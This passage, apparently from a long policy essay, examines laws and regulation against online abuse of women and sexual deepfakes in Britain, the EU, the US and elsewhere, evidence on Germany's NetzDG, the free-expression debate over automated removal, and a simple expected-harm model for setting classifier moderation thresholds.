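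On 25 November 2025, Ofcom launched guidance on women's and girls' safety that goes beyond what British law requires (*Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms*, 2025). The guidance covers misogynistic abuse, pile-ons, stalking and intimate images. Its suggestions include prompts that ask people to reconsider a post, limits on the volume of replies, and tools for blocking many accounts at once. The trial on Twitter provides some support for the prompts.

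The guidance is voluntary, so Ofcom can't fine a company just for ignoring it. Ofcom relies instead on meetings with companies and public reporting, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online*. Ofcom asked for evidence by 6 November 2026 on whether women's experiences had changed, and will publish a report on the industry's progress in summer 2027. If companies have done too little, Ofcom will consider recommending changes to the law.

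### Crimes and bans on tools

Criminal laws differ mainly in how early they intervene. Some punish a person only for sharing a fake, while others also punish making it, asking for it or having it. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared these laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly:

| Where | Conduct involving sexual fakes of adults | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
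| South Korea | Making them | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching them | 3 years |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing them | 1 year |
| Netherlands | Sharing them | 2 years |
| Australia (federal law) | Sharing them | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered them |
| Canada | Sharing them or, in some cases, threatening to | 10 years |
| Ireland | Sharing them or threatening to, with intent to harm or recklessness about harm | 7 years |
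| Florida | Making or requesting them | 5 years |

A teenager who keeps a fake nude of a classmate on his phone falls outside the offence in Directive 2024/1385, but the Netherlands could punish him. South Korea could punish him and any friends who knowingly watched a fake video of her, provided they were old enough to prosecute.

England and Wales have made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the offender wanted to humiliate the person depicted or gain sexual gratification, but the offence is relatively minor in law, since only magistrates' courts can try it.

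The Crime and Policing Act also makes it an offence for people and companies to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool for generating fake intimate images. Osborne Clarke notes that creating or requesting such an image will become a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, so platforms will have to prevent this content from appearing as well as remove it.

The Online Safety Act still doesn't cover some chatbots. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (February 2026), a chatbot falls outside the Act if it only talks to its own user, doesn't search several websites or databases, and doesn't produce pornography. The Act did cover Grok's images on X because Grok posted them on a social network. Ministers can now extend the duties to other AI services, but the new Act doesn't do so itself.

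The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that allow people to generate intimate images without consent since 2 December 2026 (Martínez Collado, 2026, *La UE amplía la lucha contra los 'deepfake' sexuales*). Under the British offence, prosecutors can charge a person merely for possessing such a tool, whereas the EU ban is a product rule that regulators enforce mainly with fines.

On the day the EU ban took effect, Britain's Ministry of Justice opened an eight-week call for evidence on abuse involving images that need not be intimate. *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) gives examples that include an ordinary photo of a woman taken from social media and reposted with sexualised or degrading comments, and humiliating pictures filmed through smart glasses. A law on such images would be much harder to apply with a classifier than one on nudity, because the abuse may be entirely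 in the caption.

### What the US Constitution allows

American lawmakers have less freedom to restrict abusive speech than European ones. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The exceptions, such as true threats, incitement and defamation, are narrow, so Congress could not simply order platforms to delete misogynistic opinions.

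Even repeated messages to one woman can be protected speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician he didn't know, frightening her so much that she cancelled performances. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state had not shown that he was aware of how threatening the messages might seem. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he meant to frighten her, but they must at least show that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his messages would frighten her.

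Laws against sharing genuine intimate images have fared better in court. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have all upheld such laws, largely because the laws protect privacy and contain limits, such as applying only when the person shown did not consent. The law on fakes is less settled, because a fake doesn't reveal a real private picture. A court would have to base its decision more on harm to the victim's dignity, reputation and safety.

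Bans on tools are even more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the same software can also make lawful pictures. In July 2026, xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. This is a commentator's view, not a court ruling, and a narrower law could survive even if this one is struck down.

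The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who make or share fake sexual images of them. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026 and sent it to the House, which had let an earlier version lapse in 2024. Federal law has allowed such lawsuits over genuine images since 2022. Suing an individual avoids the difficulties of regulating platforms, but a victim must first find out who made the image, and that person may have little money to pay damages.

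### Enforcement so far

Britain and the EU allow the largest penalties. For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, a fine of 10% of revenue would be $10 billion, while the FTC would need to establish about 188,000 violations at the maximum rate to reach the same sum. Those violations may involve fewer images than that, because each day of a continuing failure can count as another violation. Actual penalties have been far below these limits, and several had little to do with abuse of women.

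Ofcom had issued nearly a dozen fines by the time it announced an investigation into image boards in early 2026. One was a £50,000 fine in November 2025 against Itai Tech, the operator of a nudification site. Ofcom fined the company for lacking age checks to keep children away from pornography, rather than for the fake nudes. The site has since withdrawn from Britain, which helped British women a little, although people elsewhere could go on using it.

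The new rules on hash matching led to formal investigations within weeks. By 26 October 2026, Ofcom was investigating the providers of two pornography services, which it chose not to name. A finding against either would be a useful test because it would directly concern the removal and prevention of intimate images.

The Grok case is moving slowly. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Ofcom made no finding on the duties it dropped. It had not yet decided whether it had grounds for a provisional notice, which X could contest before a final decision. X restricted Grok within days of the investigation's opening. Pressure from regulators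 may therefore have had an effect long before any penalty, but governments and the press were also criticising X.

The European Commission opened its own case over Grok on 26 January 2026, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed the tool. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. That decision concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it doesn't show how the Commission will treat a failure to protect women.

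In the US, the FTC began enforcement by sending letters to large companies including Meta, Apple, Reddit, TikTok and X, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* from NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. It also warned 12 nudification companies that they appeared to lack a process for removal requests. The FTC stated in these letters that they were not a formal finding of a violation. In September 2026, the FTC was still explaining to victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), how to complain if 48 hours had passed without a removal.

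NCOSE also reports a first conviction under the Act. The criminal provisions took effect a year before the platform rules, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, so it makes sense that results against individuals came first. In Australia, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo in September 2025 to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual fakes of several prominent women, in a case brought by the country's online safety regulator. The sum could deter others whom the authorities can identify, but the case took about two years.

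### Whether the laws reduce abuse

The best studies of a platform law concern Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). It applied fully from January 2018 to social networks with more than two million users in Germany, and the Digital Services Act largely replaced it in 2024. Networks had to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal content generally within seven days. Networks that systematically failed to comply could be fined up to €50 million.

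Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko (2021) compared tweets from far-right circles in Germany with similar tweets from Austria, which had no law like NetzDG at the time. Users in both countries wrote in German about similar issues, so the Austrian tweets indicate what might have happened in Germany without the law. After NetzDG took effect, hateful language in the German tweets became somewhat less intense relative to the Austrian tweets. The comparison would be misleading if something else, such as the national debate on migration, changed only in Germany.

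Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2022) also found that posts became less hateful. Offline, anti-refugee hate crimes fell most where far-right social media use was highest, as would be expected if the law worked by changing what people saw on social media. The effect was small, with each standard deviation of far-right social media use associated with a further 1% fall in these crimes. Attitudes to refugees didn't change, so they attribute the fall to the law making attacks harder to coordinate.

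Both studies suggest that a legal duty can reduce hate, but neither measured abuse of women. The offline result may not carry over to gender-based violence, because an organised attack on a refugee shelter may depend on a public page where people recruit others, whereas a man can threaten his former wife without a page or accomplices. The fall in hateful posts seems more likely to carry over, at least for open insults and threats.

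Critics of NetzDG predicted that companies would delete whatever people reported in order to avoid fines. The companies' first reports, for January to June 2018, don't support the simplest version of that prediction:

| | Posts reported | Posts removed or blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

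All three companies rejected most complaints, but the figures don't show how many of the removed posts were legal or how many illegal ones stayed up. They also can't be used to compare the companies. Facebook's total is tiny because the company counted only complaints made through a separate NetzDG form, which was hard to find. The German authorities fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for incomplete reporting.

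Martin Eifert's 2020 evaluation for the German justice ministry found no sign of widespread over-removal. A more critical study, led by Marc Liesching in 2021, found that companies rarely applied the law itself and made nearly all their removals under their own, broader rules. If the law led companies to enforce those rules more strictly, they could have removed lawful posts without those removals appearing in the NetzDG figures.

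The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, reported in 2024 that its legal experts had classed as lawful 99.7% of the deleted comments they examined from German Facebook pages and 98.9% of those from YouTube channels. These percentages are much too high to use as an estimate of over-removal, because a lawful comment can still break a platform's rules, for example by being spam, and the owner of a page can delete comments for any reason. The study also has no comparison from before NetzDG, so it can't show how many of the deletions the law caused.

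### Early evidence on image laws

Li and colleagues' experiment on X, in which only the copyright complaints got images removed, is still the clearest evidence that a legal duty changes how a platform handles intimate images. But it concerns an older law, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act could work less well if victims struggle with the reporting forms. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US law* cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, that found platforms' reporting processes can be opaque and inconsistent.

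Faster removal from large platforms doesn't necessarily reduce the number of fakes people make. On the deepfake forums that Cuevas and Ribeiro studied, activity continued after a new US law.

Experience with copyright law also points to a risk of wrongful removals. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) examined a sample of more than 100 million copyright removal requests, most of which automated systems had sent to Google Search. Nearly a third were of questionable validity, and about 4% targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work. The error rate could be much lower for requests about intimate images, which mostly come from individuals. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal procedure lacks copyright law's counter-notices and its penalties for knowingly misrepresenting a claim.

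## The free-expression argument over automated removal

People in this debate disagree about posts that fall between rape threats, which few would defend, and criticism of a minister, which few would want platforms to delete. They also disagree about how much lawful speech it is acceptable to lose to remove abuse. Some argue that removing abuse frees women to speak. Others fear that legal pressure on platforms will silence many of the same women. A third group would rather use classifiers to limit the spread of abuse than to delete it.

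### Removing abuse so that women can speak

The American law professor Danielle Citron has made the first argument for many years. Citron (2009) wrote in *Law’s Expressive Value in Combating Cyber Gender Harassment* that rape threats and published home addresses often drive women offline. In *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, Citron and Penney (2024) reject the idea that moderation is a zero-sum game in which free speech always loses.

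In one case, a stranger, presumably a hotel employee, secretly filmed Joan, a recent law graduate, in a hotel bathroom and demanded more nude pictures. When she refused, the blackmailer sent the video to her classmates and colleagues and posted it on adult sites under her name. Pornhub took down copies at first but later stopped answering her. Joan closed her Facebook account and took down her LinkedIn profile, although she knew she would need it to change jobs. If the sites had kept removing the video, they would have restricted the blackmailer's uploads but might have kept Joan online.

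Citron and Penney also argue that a rule against abuse does more than remove posts, because it shows victims that the company or the state wants them to stay. In Penney's survey of 1,296 American adults, 87% said that a tough new law against online harassment would either not change how much they spoke and wrote online or increase it. Because that figure combines both answers, it is better evidence that such a law wouldn't frighten most people than that it would encourage them. Women were more likely than men to say that they would share more.

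Later experiments conducted with the media researcher Alexis Shore come closer to testing moderation. People who had experienced online abuse were more willing to share intimate information after learning about measures to protect intimate privacy, and platforms' measures had a larger effect than legal ones. But willingness to confide in a partner may not carry over to arguing about politics in public. The self-censorship that Posetti and colleagues found in their survey for UN Women supports the premise that abuse silences women, but it doesn't show that removing abuse leads them to speak up again.

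The legal scholar Mary Anne Franks makes a more fundamental criticism in *Speaking of Women*. She argues that defenders of free speech assume everyone already has it, so any intervention looks like a loss. In her view, women have never fully had it, because stalking, threats and harassment keep them quiet. If she is right, leaving abuse online also means deciding who gets to speak.

The American Civil Liberties Union defended neo-Nazis' right to march, arguing that a power to silence one group will be used against others. Franks calls this a slippery-slope argument and asks for evidence. She argues that because the law can distinguish criticism from defamation, it should be able to distinguish misogyny from feminism.

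Some evidence comes from outside the United States. *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2023), a report by Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur on free expression, describes how Indonesian authorities prosecuted survivors of sexual violence for criminal defamation after they spoke online about their experiences. In Pakistan, opponents of a women's march used blasphemy law to condemn it. These cases show that courts and prosecutors can't always be trusted to draw the distinctions Franks relies on. They don't prove that a rule against misogyny would be used against feminists, because neither law was meant to protect women from abuse.

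Citron and Penney write mostly about stalking, threats, doxxing and non-consensual intimate images, and their case is strongest for that conduct. Citron's proposed reform would remove legal immunity from sites that deliberately encourage such abuse or knowingly leave it up, though victims would still need a valid legal claim. It is much less clear that deleting a sexist joke addressed to nobody would make any particular woman freer to speak.

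### How legal pressure can remove too much

EFF, the American digital-rights group, focuses on how liability affects companies' incentives. Until a 2025 ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court, platforms there were generally liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it, so a complaint alone gave them little reason to delete anything. Now a platform can be liable if it leaves up unlawful content after a user's notice, unless there is reasonable doubt that the content is unlawful. EFF accepts that platforms should deal diligently with unlawful and toxic content, but warns that the new rules encourage them to remove protected speech as well.

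*Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Khan, 2021) also argues that when definitions are vague, deadlines short and fines steep, companies will probably rely on automated moderation and remove too much. The removed speech often comes from the people the rules are meant to protect, because classifiers tend to flag women who quote threats, reclaim slurs or discuss gender. Khan cites reports that platforms removed nude pictures of Indigenous women, some taken at protests, and that transgender women lose a disproportionate amount of content. These are individual cases and claims of bias, so they don't show how often platforms wrongly remove content.

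People who take this view generally want compulsory removal to cover only clearly unlawful content, with notice to the author and a right of appeal. But an appeal can't undo every mistake. EFF strongly objects to a Brazilian requirement that platforms report apparent crimes to the authorities and identify the user, seemingly without a court order. If a platform wrongly reported a woman who had written anonymously about a violent husband, restoring her post wouldn't undo the disclosure of her identity. Khan considers anonymity essential for victims of domestic violence and for feminist and LGBTQ+ activists, although it also protects abusers.

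One reply is that companies don't always give in to legal pressure, since they rejected most complaints in the first months of Germany's NetzDG. A harder problem for EFF's side is that much online gender-based violence isn't clearly unlawful. A rule that covers only illegal posts wouldn't help a journalist who receives 2,000 insults, each of them legal. She would have to leave the platform or depend on whatever it chose to do.

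### Limiting reach instead of deleting

Tech and Social Cohesion, a newsletter on platform design, argues that a classifier "need not establish that a post warrants removal" before a platform uses its score to help decide how widely to promote the post. The platform could also stop recommending similar posts one after another, ask people to reconsider before sharing, or stop paying the author. Ofcom's voluntary guidance encourages such measures.

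The argument starts from the fact that platforms already choose what people see. Malik, a 22-year-old Canadian whom the newsletter quotes from other research, said misogynistic videos dominated his feed however hard he fought against them. If the platform stopped recommending those videos, their makers would lose an audience the platform had given them, but anyone who wanted to watch the videos could still find them. Equality Now, a women's rights organisation, similarly asks governments in *The architecture of harm* (2026) to regulate algorithms and commercial incentives instead of relying only on moderation after the fact.

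Brazil has put part of this approach into law. In *Brazil Moves to Increase Citizens' Security Online*, Santos and Brant (2026) defend platforms' duty to reduce the reach of coordinated harassment, a duty they helped introduce as officials in the president's office. They argue that organised pile-ons drive women out of public life more than individual insults do. They also point out that the regulator cannot order platforms to remove specific posts, which should make it harder for a government to use the system against its critics.

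The main objection is that reducing a post's reach also restricts speech, and the author may never find out. A woman whose article on abortion gets forty readers can't tell whether the platform demoted it or people weren't interested. Secrecy also encourages false accusations. In 2023 the Republican congresswoman Lauren Boebert accused Twitter of hiding her posts, which former executives denied. Citron and Penney note that no evidence supported her claim, but users have no easy way to check such a denial. Texas included "de-boost" in its legal definition of censoring.

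Platforms could notify users whose posts they demote and let them appeal, as they do with removals. Khan wants companies to report publicly on lesser measures such as demotion too. Demotion notices would help a persistent harasser learn which wording avoids detection, but so do removal notices.

Platforms could also let each reader choose the filter. The social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to independent services that label posts, and those labels largely determine which posts are hidden, blurred or flagged for each user. This avoids most of the secrecy, and a woman can hide insults from her own view without silencing anyone. But her own filter can't protect her from a post that gives her address, because the danger comes from other people reading it.

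### Irene Khan's attempt at a reconciliation

Khan's 2021 report was the first in the 27-year history of her post to deal only with gender and free expression. In it she argues that there can be "no trade-off" between a woman's right to be free from violence and the right to free expression. She describes online violence as a form of "gendered censorship", a term she also applies to repression by governments, families and religious authorities. On this view, a state fails to protect free speech both when it ignores rape threats against journalists and when it bans feminist websites.

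To apply both rights at once, Khan recommends matching the response to the severity of the harm. She takes her framework from the Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance on incitement to hatred:

| Kind of speech | Response |
|---|---|
| Presents a real and imminent danger of serious harm, with clear intent | Criminal law |
| Harmful, but below that level | Possibly a civil claim |
| Offensive or intolerant | Education, condemnation and other non-legal measures |

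The same guidance has a six-part test for the most serious hate speech, covering the context, the speaker, the intent, the content and form, the extent of the speech, and the likelihood of harm. A court can hear evidence on all six, but a classifier that sees only the text can assess the content and perhaps a little of the context, so it can't reliably place a post in Khan's categories. For example, "Someone should teach her a lesson" could be an empty remark or an instruction to followers who know where the woman lives.

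Khan suggests that, besides deleting posts, platforms cut off advertising income, check facts and, where appropriate, respond with messages of their own. She also suggests stronger penalties for repeat offenders. In 2023 she put more emphasis on system design and less on individual posts, and praised the EU's Digital Services Act for requiring companies to assess and reduce risks. She wrote that the priority should be "empowerment rather than censorship" because gendered disinformation aims to disempower women.

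The same report repeats that there can be no trade-off, but also calls for "a careful balancing of interests". These statements are compatible if the first is about rights and the second about methods. Even if a society refuses to give up either right, a platform with an imperfect classifier still has to decide how many harmless posts it will risk removing to catch one more threat, and Khan's principle doesn't specify that number.

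### The US visa bans

In December 2025 the argument over moderation became a matter of American immigration policy. On 23 December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the United States, accusing them of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress viewpoints they opposed. US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) sets out why he named each of them:

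| Person | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Their work at HateAid, a German non-profit that helps targets of online abuse to seek removal and legal redress |
| Imran Ahmed | Research and campaigns by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which he runs |
| Clare Melford | The Global Disinformation Index's risk ratings for news sites |
| Thierry Breton | A 2024 letter in which, as a European commissioner, he warned Elon Musk of penalties under EU law |

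Fortune (2025) reported that Rubio called such efforts "extraterritorial censorship". The concern has some basis, because a platform that changes its rules to avoid a European fine may apply the new rules to what Americans write to each other. It applies much more to Breton, who had represented a regulator, than to HateAid, which can ask a platform or a court to act but can't fine anyone.

The bans also penalised people for advocacy and research. US immigration law protects foreigners from exclusion over statements that would be lawful in the United States, unless the secretary of state personally decides that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. Ahmed was already a US permanent resident, and he had to obtain a court order to prevent his detention.

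A coalition of technology researchers sued, reporting that some of its members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public. On 14 July 2026 the court suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably burdens protected speech because of the viewpoint expressed. In late October the two sides were still arguing over what the order covers. Opposing over-removal doesn't commit anyone to treating help for victims as censorship. EFF, which has warned about over-removal, filed a brief in support of the researchers, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

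### The disagreement as a threshold

A simple formula shows how people who agree on the facts can still disagree about a post. Suppose a platform can only delete a post or leave it up. Let p be the probability that the post is abusive, W the harm done by removing a harmless post, and M the harm done by missing an abusive one. The expected harm from deleting is (1 − p) × W, because deletion is a mistake only if the post is harmless. The expected harm from leaving it up is p × M. The platform should therefore delete when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

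p > W / (W + M)

The threshold is 4/5, or 0.8, if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed abusive post (W = 4M), and 1/5, or 0.2, if the reverse is true (M = 4W). A post with an even chance of being abusive would stay up under the first threshold and be deleted under the second.

W and M also depend on the kind of post. Missing a threat that includes a home address could lead to a death, so a person who wants a threshold of 0.8 for sexist jokes could reasonably want 0.2 or less for such threats. People may disagree partly because they have different kinds of posts in mind.

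Appeals change the threshold too. If a quick and fair appeal reduces the harm of a wrongful removal from 4M to M, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. It is therefore reasonable to remove more content when the safeguards that critics of removal ask for are in place.

A company, however, will tend to use its own costs instead of society's. Suppose that wrongly deleting a picture costs a platform $10 in lost goodwill, while leaving up an unlawful one carries a 1% chance of the $53,088 maximum penalty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an expected cost of about $531. The company would then minimise its costs by deleting any reported picture with more than a 10/541, or about 2%, chance of being unlawful, so it would delete one with only a 3% chance. The $10 cost and the 1% chance are invented, but the example shows how penalising only one kind of mistake can lead to over-removal even when nobody at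 the company wants to suppress speech.

The formula requires a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a classifier's scores match the true probabilities on test data in which 43% of posts are abusive, as in ALTO. On a platform where 1% are abusive and nothing else differs, a post that scores 0.8 has only about a 5% chance of being abusive. Under the formula, even someone who considers missed abuse four times as bad as wrongful removal would leave it up. A true probability of 0.2 would correspond to a score of about 0.95, and a true probability of 0.8 to a score of about 0.997.

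### Why warnings and reviews justify lower thresholds

A milder measure does less harm to the author of a harmless post, but it also prevents less of the harm from an abusive one. If it causes a share a of the harm of wrongful deletion and prevents a share b of the harm of abuse, it is better than doing nothing when:

p > aW / (aW + bM)

Suppose a warning before posting causes a harmless author 1% of the harm of deletion and prevents 10% of the harm of abuse. If wrongly deleting a harmless post does four times as much harm as missing an abusive one (W = 4M), the threshold is 0.29 for a warning and 0.8 for deletion. If missing the abusive post does four times as much harm (M = 4W), the thresholds are 0.02 and 0.2.

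Human review works differently, because it takes a reviewer's time whether or not the post is abusive. Give the smaller of W and M a value of 1 and the larger a value of 4, and let each review cost 0.1. If reviewers always decide correctly before anyone sees the post, the best choices are:

| | Wrongful removal is four times as bad | Missed abuse is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up without review | Below 0.10 | Below 0.025 |
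| Send to a reviewer | 0.10 to 0.975 | 0.025 to 0.90 |
| Delete automatically | Above 0.975 | Above 0.90 |

Review becomes worthwhile at a much lower probability of abuse than deletion does, and having reviewers available raises the threshold for automatic deletion. The two people who disagreed about the post with an even chance of being abusive would now both send it to a reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, take time and can read only a small share of posts, so in practice the range of probabilities that justifies review would be narrower.

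Under the formula, hidden demotion also deserves a lower threshold than deletion only if it reduces the harm to innocent authors by a larger proportion than it reduces the protection from abuse. If demotion cuts a post's views by 80%, it may cause 80% of the harm of wrongful deletion and prevent 80% of the harm of abuse, which leaves the threshold unchanged. A platform might meet the condition by withholding a post from strangers' recommendations while still showing it to the author's followers. A secret demotion without appeal could even do more harm to an innocent author than an open removal that the platform reverses within an hour.

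### What evidence can and can't settle

Much of this argument is about facts that researchers could establish. A platform could measure its error rates on a random sample of posts, separately for each language and for the kinds of speech that classifiers often misjudge. It could also check whether 80% of the posts its classifier scores at 0.8 are abusive. The randomised trial with women journalists suggested earlier would test Citron and Penney's main claim directly.

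The relative size of W and M is a separate question. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them harmless, and fifty women who had gone quiet respond by writing ten harmless posts each. Harmless speech has increased by 400 posts. Someone who wants as much harmless speech as possible would approve. Someone else could accept the same counts and still object that the people who wrote the 100 posts had done nothing wrong, and that a platform shouldn't silence them for the benefit of others.

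The underlying disagreement is about whether silencing someone is worse than failing to stop others from silencing her. Khan and Franks count both as losses of free expression. Many civil libertarians consider silencing someone directly worse, particularly when a government is behind the removal. A trial can measure how often each happens but not how much worse one is than the other.

A platform that removes posts automatically has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed abusive post. If scores are true probabilities and deletion is the only option, a threshold of t implies that a wrongful removal is t / (1 − t) times as bad, or 19 times as bad at a threshold of 0.95. Platforms rarely publish their thresholds, so women who receive the abuse and people who lose harmless posts can't see how the company has weighed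 the two harms or argue for a different weighting.
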